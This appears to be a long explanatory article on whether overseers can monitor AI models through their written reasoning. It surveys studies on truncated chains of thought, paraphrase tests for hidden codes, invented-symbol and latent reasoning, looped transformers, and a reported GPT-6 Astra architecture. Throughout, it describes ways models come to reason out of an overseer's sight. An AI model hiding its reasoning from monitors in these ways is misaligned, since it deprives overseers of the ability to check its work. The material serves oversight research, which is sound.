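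Modern models write far more reasoning than earlier ones, and cutting it short can reduce their accuracy more than not letting them reason at all. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) limited four models to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they normally used on mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% of the problems right with half its usual tokens, and 53% when told to answer without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash got 17% with a tenth of its usual tokens and 67% when told not to reason. Grok 4.1 was much less sensitive and still got 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

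Su and colleagues suggest that a broken chain misleads the model because it contains unfinished steps that the model completes wrongly. They also suggest that DeepSeek's training may have made it dependent on finishing its reasoning. But the model may have run out of tokens before giving an answer. The paper describes a limit on length but does not mention asking the model for an answer once it reached that limit, a step that Lanham and colleagues took.

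The scores without reasoning are also doubtful, because the experimenters relied on an instruction to keep the models from reasoning. They set each limit relative to the length a model normally used under the same instructions. The problems came from AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Gemini got 67% right when limited to a tenth of its normal length, which would have been too short to hold an answer if it normally replied with just a number. Either its replies contained a good deal of other text, possibly reasoning, or the limit had no effect on them. The results show that an abrupt cut can do severe damage, but they are weak evidence that these models can do competition mathematics without writing.

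### Testing whether the words matter

A fall in accuracy shows that the chain of thought was helping, but not necessarily through its readable content. The extra tokens could let the model do more computation, or the model's choice of words and punctuation could carry a hidden code. Lanham and colleagues tested both possibilities, and also whether the model followed its written reasoning.

For the last of these, the experimenters inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the experimenters changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%. Since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%, so the altered reasoning had changed its answer. Across the eight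 sets of questions, inserted mistakes changed answers most often in the sets where early answering also changed them most often.

To test whether extra tokens help regardless of content, the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, using up to as many tokens as the longest reasoning they had collected for the question. The dots did not improve accuracy on any set of questions and slightly lowered it on some. To test whether the wording contained a hidden code, the researchers had the reasoning reworded. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording did not seem to carry important information.

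This model's reasoning therefore probably helped through its ordinary meaning rather than its exact wording. The same may not be true of current reasoning models. The model tested here was trained on human ratings to be a helpful assistant, and its few sentences of reasoning had not been shaped by long training with outcome rewards. In a model such as o3, which used "watchers" and "vantage" with unusual meanings, training has had much more opportunity to produce useful wording that a paraphrase would destroy.

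All these tests put the model in an unfamiliar situation, which can exaggerate the losses. Biddulph argued this about the loan experiment, and Lanham and colleagues suggest unfamiliarity as a reason for the slight losses when dots replace the reasoning.

Ariel and colleagues' data give some idea of how much forcing a brief answer affects accuracy. When models chose to answer a competition problem briefly, they were right 24.3% of the time, compared with 27.9% for forced answers to the same problems. Forcing an answer, by writing the start of the reply and cutting it off, therefore didn't obviously reduce accuracy on average, although it had an unusual effect on one model's answers. This doesn't settle the matter for reasoning models, because any brief answer may be unfamiliar to them. Retraining a model to work without written steps removes this problem.

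### Reasoning that continues after the answer is available

Early answering can also show when a model first has enough information to answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice on four-option questions. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the choice from the model's internal states. They also interrupted the model and forced an answer. Finally, they gave the text so far to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked whether the model had indicated an answer yet.

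On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice well from the start. Gemini could find an answer in the text only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted the model's choice with more than 90% confidence, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

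Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe and the reader of the text by comparing how fast their predictions improved as the text got longer. A score near zero means both improved at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The study calls reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer it already holds with confidence. The word implies pretence, which the experiment can't establish. A student who guesses an answer immediately and then checks the other options would produce the same pattern, and the checking would sometimes correct a mistake. Still, much of the text on easy questions had little effect on the outcome. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and preserved 97% of the original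 accuracy.

Some of the text did reflect real uncertainty. Steps in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization were less than half as common when the probe was confident throughout. But the researchers found no consistent link between when these steps occurred and when the probe's prediction changed. On the same questions, the probe generally needed more of the text to predict the answers of smaller models based on R1, so a more capable model may have less need of its written reasoning for a given task.

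In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) intervened more directly. They ran a model on a question and its reasoning, then replaced the model's internal states at the reasoning text with states from a run without reasoning. If this lowered the probability of the correct answer much more than the same replacement elsewhere did, the answer depended on the reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the influence of the reasoning was 0 for both factual questions and as high as 0.56 for a logic problem.

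This pilot used eight prompts and a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about larger models. Even with its reasoning intact, the model gave every correct answer a probability of less than one in 200,000. The experiment therefore measured changes in the probability of text that the model would almost never have written.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

None of these experiments followed a model through training, so they can't show whether outcome rewards make its reasoning more or less useful. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did follow a model through training in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They defined one measure of whether the model uses its reasoning and another of whether a reader can use it.

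Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is based on forced answers. The experimenter cuts the reasoning after every token and records p, the probability that the model then gives to the answer it chose after its full reasoning. If the reasoning has T tokens:

CIR = (1 ÷ T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over every cut k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is zero when they are equal. With base-2 logarithms, it reaches 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

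Suppose two models write the same solution to the earlier question about 18 pens, where a pack of 6 costs 4 dollars. To keep the example short, the table shows cuts after each sentence instead of each token.

| Last sentence before the cut | Model A: probability of "12" | Model A: divergence | Model B: probability of "12" | Model B: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First find the number of packs. | 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.80 | 0.014 |
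| 18 ÷ 6 = 3. | 0.50 | 0.147 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Each pack costs 4. | 0.50 | 0.147 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 × 4 = 12. | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Average (CIR)** | | **0.21** | | **0.004** |

Model A needs the text to reach its answer. Model B would almost certainly have given the same answer without it.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) is measured with a second model, the verifier. The experimenter deletes the answer from the reasoning and asks the verifier to work it out, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. In the example, the deletion leaves "3 × 4 =" at the end, so the verifier can reach 12 without seeing the question. Both models score 1 because they wrote the same text. If a model had written only "Find the number of packs, then multiply by the price", a verifier would need the question to get 12, and SR would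 be 0.

Using both measures helps distinguish whether the chain matters from whether its readable content does. Model B's reasoning is clear but hardly used. A model that reasoned in a private code could instead have a high CIR and an SR of 0. Even high scores on both don't prove that the model uses the text as a reader would, because the same words could mean different things to the model and the reader.

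Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO separately on each of 40 tasks, including matrix operations, number puzzles and geometry, and rewarded only the answers. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the reasoning had almost no influence on the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

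The reasoning that lost its influence was usually vague rather than garbled. On the matrix task, the model began writing a general plan or repeating part of the instructions, without intermediate results, even as it got more answers right. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. That text is readable, but an overseer can't use it to learn how the model solved the puzzle.

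Yu and colleagues think this happened because the model could learn many of the tasks without written reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, versions of the model trained to answer directly did about as well. This fits Biddulph's account of vestigial reasoning.

The low CIR scores are more convincing than the high ones. CIR relies on interrupting the model, and this unfamiliar situation could raise the score even if the text contained nothing useful. It is less likely to produce a score near zero, which requires the model to give nearly the same answer wherever the experimenter stops it. SR is also lenient, because a text can pass without containing every step. The models also had at most 7 billion parameters, and training allowed them only 1,024 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than current reasoning models often use.

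The result was the opposite on harder problems. When Yu and colleagues used the same training on the most difficult level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The model also wrote longer and more detailed reasoning. On these problems, another model could follow the text that helped the trained model find the answer, and training made that text more informative without rewarding readability.

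## Experiments that train models without readable steps

Developers might train a model without readable steps to get more right answers, or to get about as many with fewer tokens, which saves time and money. Most experiments in this section found savings. Gains in accuracy are rarer, and the clearest come from tasks that mainly involve recognising what is in an image.

### Length penalties

The mildest change is to train the model to reason in fewer words, while still using ordinary language. A simple length penalty subtracts a little reward for each token, so the shortest correct attempt gets the highest reward. When applied to every problem, the penalty also discourages long reasoning on problems that need it.

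Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, made the penalty depend on difficulty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, using a version of GRPO that compares the attempts at a question in pairs. If most attempts are right, the question counts as easy, and a right attempt i gets this credit when compared with another right attempt j:

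credit = Rᵢ − Rⱼ − β × tanh[(Lᵢ − Lⱼ) ÷ s]

R is an attempt's reward, L is its length, s is the standard deviation of the lengths in the group, and β is the strength of the preference for short text. The tanh function keeps the length term between −β and +β. On hard questions, a right attempt instead gets extra credit for being longer than a wrong one. On questions in between, length doesn't count. The software averages each attempt's credits and then rescales the averages within the group, as ordinary GRPO does with rewards.

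Suppose four attempts at an easy question are all correct, earn equal rewards and take 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. Their average credits are 0.88β, 0.32β, −0.32β and −0.88β. Dividing these by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1.33, +0.48, −0.48 and −1.33. β cancels out, so when every attempt is correct, a tiny preference for shorter attempts has the same effect as a large one, as with DeepSeek's language-consistency reward.

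In normal use, the preference shortened the reasoning by about 12%, to an average of 207 tokens on visual tasks and 416 on reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 63.9% with the preference and 63.7% without it. Favouring the shortest correct attempt regardless of difficulty lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on visual tasks and 0.5 on reasoning tasks.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model for longer and stopped filtering the questions, so that easy ones dominated. The reasoning shrank to a nearly fixed template of about 10 tokens. Accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.6% on visual tasks and from 56.5% to 44.3% on reasoning tasks. Overtraining on easy questions may have caused some of this drop by itself, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the missing text.

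The gap between the two kinds of task still makes sense. When the model misread an image, the mistake usually came early, and its reasoning was about as long as when it was right (a median of 216 tokens, compared with 214). Writing more would probably not have helped it read images more accurately.

### Reinforcement learning on answers alone

A developer can also leave out the reasoning stage and reward the model for a direct answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tried this with a model that judges which of two answers, images or videos is better. They fine-tuned the reasoning version on judgements written by GPT-4o, then on its own correct judgements, and then trained it with GRPO. They trained the answer-only version with GRPO alone. The table shows both versions' accuracy at judging answers to questions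 about images.

| Version | General questions | Hallucinations | Reasoning questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.5% | 58.1% | 65.1% | 67.5% |
| Answer-only GRPO | 77.8% | 59.1% | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| With reasoning, before GRPO | 77.6% | 64.9% | 65.4% | 72.1% |
| With reasoning, after GRPO | 78.1% | 72.7% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| The same model answering directly | 77.9% | 70.5% | 65.4% | 73.1% |

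Wang and colleagues conclude that training on final answers alone fails to teach the underlying reasoning. But GRPO improved the answer-only version by 1.5 points and the version with reasoning by 1.7. Most of the gap between them appeared during earlier fine-tuning that only the reasoning version received. Nearly all of the gap is in one category, hallucinations, where the judge has to detect made-up details.

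The last row matters more for readability. After training with reasoning, the model lost only 0.7 points when it answered directly, and it still scored 4.1 points higher than the answer-only version. Most of the benefit of the readable text therefore came during training. A developer could train such a model with readable reasoning and then release it with the reasoning switched off.

A second comparison comes from *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* by Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), who trained small models to read several solutions by a larger model and give a final answer. One version had a reasoning stage, and the other, called "No Think", answered immediately. Leaving out the reasoning stage lowered the average score over five mathematics tests by at most 3.7 points, compared with 4.8 in the first comparison.

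| Size of the small model | 5 solutions, with reasoning stage | 5 solutions, No Think | 10 solutions, with reasoning stage | 10 solutions, No Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 49.0% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.3% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 51.7% |
| 3 billion | 55.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 55.4% |

Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so one question on each together moves the average by more than a point, which accounts for nearly all of the largest model's 1.3-point loss with five solutions. The 3.7-point loss in the middle row is harder to dismiss, because more than half of it comes from a 9.8-point drop on 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

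The "thinking" version hardly reasoned. Its text shrank quickly during training, and it often repeated the placeholder "reasoning process here", as one of Yu and colleagues' models did. The experiment therefore mostly compares a model that writes no reasoning with one that writes almost none. Both versions could also read another model's worked solutions before they answered. The largest model answered 93.3% of grade-school problems correctly, and in 87.7% of all cases it did so by copying an answer from one of the solutions. It had little need to reason for itself because the solutions already contained the steps.

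Qi and colleagues also tried to get readable explanations by fine-tuning on written-out comparisons before reinforcement learning. They report that this lowered performance by 1–2%, although some of the smaller models improved.

### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, models have been more accurate without written reasoning. *Perception-R1* (2025) tested reinforcement learning on visual tasks such as counting objects and reading text in images. Adding an explicit reasoning stage, in both training and use, worsened results on all four tasks. *Perception-R1* suggests that such tasks depend on visual rather than verbal logic.

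*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) studied the related problem of telling very similar categories apart. Too much written reasoning lowered accuracy, both in models without extra training and in models trained for the task, and concise reasoning worked better. This supports shortening the reasoning, but not necessarily removing it.

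Two studies found no benefit from reasoning on text tasks, which is a weaker result than finding harm. In *GenCLS++* (2025), including a rationale did not seem to improve text classification, and responses sometimes became much shorter during reinforcement learning without any instruction to be brief. In *TongSearch-QR* (2025), explicit thinking did not improve a model that rewrites search queries. In both cases, answering directly would save tokens.

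Results on visual tasks conflict. *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (2025) concludes that thinking is essential for models that process images, although longer thinking does not always help. Differences in the models and tasks may explain the disagreement.

*Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) uses "No-Thinking" reinforcement learning by default for recognition, citing evidence that it can beat training with reasoning on classification, especially in small models. The prompt ends with "Please directly output the answer", and the model gets a reward only if its output exactly matches the correct label, so it would get no reward if it included any reasoning.

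### Answer-only training that brings reasoning back

Readable steps can return if a model's thinking is switched off but it is still allowed to reason in its reply. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with thinking switched off. They used GRPO and rewarded correct answers, but did not prevent the models from reasoning in their replies.

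The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and expressions of second thoughts, such as "wait", rose from 1.3 to 13 per reply. With thinking on, the original model got 74% right and wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens. The trained model had started reasoning again, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it had learned to do without reasoning.

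Zhu and colleagues tested whether the returning reasoning explained the gain. They found a small part of the model's internal activity that differs between the two modes. Replacing it with the original model's values removed 75% of the improvement. When they exaggerated the change that training had made to the model's weights, the model began to write the marker that closes a thinking stage in up to 51% of its replies, although no such stage was open. Its accuracy reached at most 72%, below the original model's 74% with thinking on.

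The reward pushed the model towards reasoning because, among attempts at the same question, GRPO favoured those that looked more like the model's thinking mode. On hard mathematics, a reward for right answers can therefore encourage a model to write more of its reasoning. To show that a model improved without reasoning, researchers need evidence about the length and content of its replies, as Ariel and colleagues also showed in their work on requested answers.

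### Invented symbols

A different approach keeps the extra tokens but replaces the words with symbols that have no meaning at first. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) call this Abstract Chain-of-Thought (Abstract-CoT). They added 64 symbols, with names such as F and BB, to a model's vocabulary. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these symbols and then answers in ordinary language.

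Training gives the symbols a use in several steps:

1. The model reads a question, a readable solution, a row of symbols and the answer. The software prevents the answer from drawing on the readable solution directly, so anything useful in that solution has to pass through the symbols. The first rows of symbols are random, and the model chooses the later ones.
2. The readable solution disappears. The model writes symbols from the question alone and learns to produce them, followed by the right answer.
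3. After three rounds of these two steps, the model goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO. Another language model scores its replies, and the software allows only the new symbols during the reasoning stage.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The tests are MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME 2025.

| Training | MATH-500 | Tokens | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
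|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 1,205 | 44.9% | 767 | 23.3% | 3,981 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 85.8% | 394 | 39.4% | 499 | 18.9% | 2,745 |
| Ordinary reasoning, fine-tuning and GRPO | 92.6% | 1,671 | 51.5% | 1,382 | 25.6% | 9,343 |
| Abstract-CoT, GRPO only | 82.0% | 118 | 41.9% | 142 | 18.9% | 2,849 |
| Abstract-CoT, full training | 90.8% | 144 | 50.5% | 174 | 24.4% | 3,438 |

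With full training, Abstract-CoT was 1.0 to 1.8 points less accurate than ordinary reasoning on these tests and used 2.7 to 11.6 times fewer tokens. It did slightly better on two others, scoring 58.8 versus 58.1 on questions that require combining several facts, and reaching a win rate of 60.8% versus 58.4% on general instructions. A 3-billion-parameter model also scored 0.6 points higher on MATH-500 with symbols.

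Shuffling the symbols lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the untrained model, and keeping only the first 32 lowered it to 84.6%. Nobody knows what the symbols mean. Ramji and colleagues found that the model used a few symbols very often and most rarely, much like words in a natural language. They take this as a sign of meaningful concepts, but many processes that don't involve meaning also produce this pattern.

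The comparison with ordinary reasoning has some weaknesses. The token counts include the final reply, and the symbols take up at most 128 tokens. If that limit also applied on AIME, the model wrote more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text after the symbols, which is enough to contain a lot of readable reasoning. The researchers also ran Qwen3 with its thinking mode off. With thinking mode on, Zhu and colleagues measured 74% on earlier years of AIME, so the ordinary reasoning in the table is probably far from the best the model can do. The table also has no version trained with GRPO on direct answers alone, so it is hard to tell how much the symbols contributed and how much came from reinforcement learning.

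Reinforcement learning alone did not create a useful code. Without the readable solutions in the first step, the model performed slightly worse with the symbols than it had before training. The experiment that rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for illegible text had a similar result. Both results suggest that a model is unlikely to develop a useful private code during ordinary training, at least at these sizes. Ramji and colleagues show, however, that developers can teach one deliberately.

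Models that process images can also mix words with invented symbols. On visual tasks, Chen and colleagues' model used codes for image features as about a third of its reasoning tokens. When the researchers replaced the codes with a single meaningless token during fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on visual tasks and 1.1 points on reasoning tasks. The codes seem to carry some information that a person can't read, but the model depended on them only slightly.

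### Moving the steps inside the model

A model can also learn from readable steps and then stop writing them, with nothing written in their place. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) did this in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, using a method they called stepwise internalization. They first trained a model to write out full solutions. They then deleted the first few tokens of each solution and trained the model again, deleting a few more each time until it went straight from question to answer.

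For 12 × 34, the full solution contains the partial products 48 and 360, and the last stage of training contains only the answer, 408. GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy this way. It answered 11 times as fast as when it wrote out the steps. The same model trained on answers alone got no nine-digit problems right and only 29% of four-digit problems. Both final models answer directly, so the difference in accuracy comes from the readable steps in training.

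Even on multiplication, the model could internalize only some of the steps when the numbers had 11 digits. It got more than 70% of the problems right at four times the speed of full reasoning, but none right once all the written steps were removed. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after internalization and 38% when trained on answers alone. Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, scored 74%, 31% and 28% under the same conditions, so it kept almost none of the benefit of written steps after internalization.

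Continuous latent reasoning also gives the model extra computation, but without any tokens. Coconut, an influential early method, feeds the model's last internal state back in as its next input instead of picking a word. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how the model starts training with fully written solutions and gradually learns to compress the first step, then the first two, and eventually all of them into internal states.

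An internal state doesn't have to commit to one word, so it can keep several lines of reasoning open. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) tested this by sampling many continuations. The share of questions with at least one right answer in 100 attempts was more than 20% higher with latent than with explicit reasoning. This shows that latent reasoning produces a wider range of candidate answers, but not that the model's single best answer is more often right. Errors can build up from one state to the next. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that with Coconut and a related method, CODI, training becomes unstable and the states become nearly alike as the number of latent steps grows.

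Earlier methods for reasoning without readable steps had kept up with written reasoning only in very small models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) introduced a method called LOTUS that largely closed the gap at 3 billion parameters. LOTUS places six blocks of hidden positions, 150 in total, between the question and the answer, and passes them all through the model's layers six times. During training, the model also learns to predict, from each position, the word or symbol at the matching place in a readable solution. After training, it goes directly from the hidden positions to the answer.

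| Model | Written steps | Best earlier latent method tested | LOTUS | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 38.3% |

These scores are for GSM8K. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, the 3-billion-parameter LOTUS model averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written steps. Most of this gain came from one easy set, and LOTUS scored a percentage point lower on the hardest set.

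The time saving was clearer. LOTUS took 133 milliseconds to reason through a problem, compared with 339 for written steps in compact mathematical notation. The saving was larger when the steps were full sentences, the easiest format for a person to follow. LOTUS then took 141 milliseconds, compared with 964 for written steps, and accuracy was about the same (68.1% and 68.4%).

LOTUS is less opaque than Abstract-CoT. When its hidden positions are converted into words, the first choice is the expected token 71% of the time. An overseer could use this readout, but the model is explicitly trained to predict those tokens at these positions, so a match doesn't prove that it reaches its answer through the steps shown.

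The method also depends heavily on its readable targets, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3% without them. It has not been tested on problems for which reasoning models write thousands of tokens. Fan and colleagues chose six blocks because 99% of GSM8K solutions have no more than six steps.

### Why efficiency may be enough

A developer might accept a small loss of accuracy because the money saved can pay for other improvements, such as making several attempts at each problem. On MATH-500, one attempt with ordinary reasoning uses about as many tokens as eleven with Abstract-CoT. In the mathematics tests of Qi and colleagues, single solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model were right 45.5% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer among five solutions raised this to 49.7%, and letting their trained 3-billion-parameter model choose the answer instead raised it to 56.1%. If repeated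 attempts help Abstract-CoT as much, it could be more accurate than ordinary reasoning for the same money.

Shorter reasoning also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. With DeepSeek's 16 attempts per question, any saving per attempt would be multiplied by 16. But the new methods can take a lot of compute to train. Stepwise internalization took 22 rounds of training in Ramji and colleagues' comparison, so it would save compute overall only for a model that answers many questions.

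In mathematics, Abstract-CoT's reduction in tokens also shrank on harder problems, from 11.6 times fewer on MATH-500 to 2.7 times fewer on AIME. LOTUS has been tested only on short problems. A developer of a frontier model would need similar reductions on much longer reasoning before giving up written steps.

Stepwise internalization, Abstract-CoT and LOTUS all train models on readable solutions, so a developer who uses these methods still has to produce or collect those solutions. An overseer could inspect the solutions to the training problems, but they would not show how the finished model reached its answer to a new question.

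## How better pretraining and new architectures reduce the need for written steps

A model can also stop writing steps because it no longer needs them. Most adults don't write anything down to work out 7 × 8, and a stronger language model can often do in a single forward pass what a weaker one needs many tokens to do. The remaining text may be in clear English, but an overseer learns less from it because the model does less of its reasoning there. The title of a July 2026 paper states the problem: *Not all LLM reasoning is visible in the chain-of-thought*.

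In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect what an overseer can learn from a model's written reasoning. The researchers tracked no-CoT capability, which is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning when instructed to. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers call both quantities "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

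### Measuring what a model can do without writing

Researchers often express no-CoT capability as a time horizon. They collect problems, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and have the model answer without any written working. The horizon is usually the problem length at which the model succeeds half the time. A common way to find it is to fit a curve such as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

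Here t is the time a person needs to solve a problem, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. With a horizon of 6 minutes and β = 1, the model would solve 75% of 2-minute problems, 50% of 6-minute problems and 25% of 18-minute problems. The model itself may answer in a second or two.

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models solve mathematics problems without written steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives the institute's figures from December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

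Some of this jump may not be real. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute had produced an earlier estimate of about 30 minutes for the card. The institute warned at the time that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would have inflated the estimate. The commentary would have estimated 5 to 9 minutes, based on Astra's general ability. Outsiders can't repeat the test because they can't switch off Astra's reasoning.

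### Why better text prediction helps

OpenAI found that no-CoT capability improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Suppose a model predicts a four-token text and gives the correct tokens probabilities of ½, ¼, ¼ and ⅛. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

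A plausible reason for the link is that people leave out most of their working when they write. A web page may state that 12 × 34 = 408 without showing the partial products, and a program may print a result that depends on twenty earlier lines. To predict the next token well in such text, a model has to do the missing calculation in a single pass through its network. Pretraining therefore rewards computation without written steps, though developers don't aim for this.

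Such tokens are rare, so a model can get much better at unwritten calculation with only a small change in perplexity. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of an unwritten calculation, and a better model gives these tokens a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.01. If nothing else changes, perplexity falls by less than half a percent. Perplexity also falls when a model learns more facts or imitates writing styles better, which may not help it reason. The close relationship OpenAI reports suggests these abilities have tended to improve together.

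draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the correlation and argues that lowering perplexity reliably makes models better at working without verbalizing their reasoning. The post asks all leading developers to publish the relationship between their base models' perplexity and no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models doesn't isolate the cause, though. Models with lower perplexity are often larger, and larger models usually have more layers, which directly increases how much they can compute in one run.

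The measures described so far would do little about this, whatever its exact cause. A language-consistency reward, for example, acts on the words a model writes and can't restore a step that the model no longer needs to write. Developers also have a strong reason to keep lowering perplexity, because doing so makes their models better at almost everything.

### Looped transformers

Changes to the architecture can add unwritten computation more directly. A looped transformer runs a block of its layers several times before it chooses each token, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) explains that the model reuses the same parameters on every pass, so it does more computation without adding parameters.

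A model with 60 layers might run the middle 20 three times. Each token would then go through 20 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 100 layers of computation. A result from layer 40 would get back to layer 21 on the next pass without going through a written token.

In November 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines released an open model of this kind that runs its middle layers three times for every token (*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026). The model uses 3.4 billion parameters per token, or 5.4 billion counting repeated uses separately. The looped layers must therefore contain about 1 billion parameters, and running them two extra times increases the computation per token by roughly 60%.

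The company also released a research version in which the number of passes can vary. The weights stay the same, so the effect of extra passes can be measured in isolation. The model's no-CoT time horizon was 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, scores kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as the model had used in training. Extra passes did not help on tests of factual knowledge, which depends mostly on how many parameters a model has.

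The chain of thought became shorter as the number of passes increased, but it stayed legible, so a legibility score would not have shown that the model was doing more of its reasoning between tokens. Thinking Machines also found no upward trend in tests of sabotage. The horizons are short compared with Astra's, as expected for a model small enough for a laptop, and the tests may not be comparable.

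The design isn't limited to three passes. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a 7-million-parameter looped model that solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Its results kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. Earlier looped models tended to get worse with many passes, because later updates overwrote correct deductions and could undo a finished solution. The new model learns which earlier results to keep, which removes one technical obstacle to long private reasoning. But Sudoku is a narrow task with fixed rules, and the model is thousands of times smaller than Inkling 2 Mini, so the result doesn't show that a language model could reason privately for this long.

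Looped models produce some intermediate states that an overseer could use. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* notes that the state after each pass can be converted into a prediction of the next token. These predictions show which word the model favours at each point, but not why. The paper uses the difference between early and late predictions to choose better tokens, which raised one 2.6-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 61.9% to 73.3%. With this method, looped models could make half as many passes and still match or exceed their usual performance. A developer could use the method to reduce hidden computation, or keep all the passes and get the higher score.

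### The report about GPT-6 Astra

The claim that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer comes from a report published at the start of September 2026 by The Information, a technology news outlet, which attributed it to a person with knowledge of Astra's development. The outlet said the limitation wasn't necessarily significant in Astra itself, but that people at OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers pushed the technique further. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, was among the first to respond. A week after the report, Raschka (2026), in the technical article *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, referred to the architecture as a rumour, and in December draganover still wrote that Astra was "reportedly" looped.

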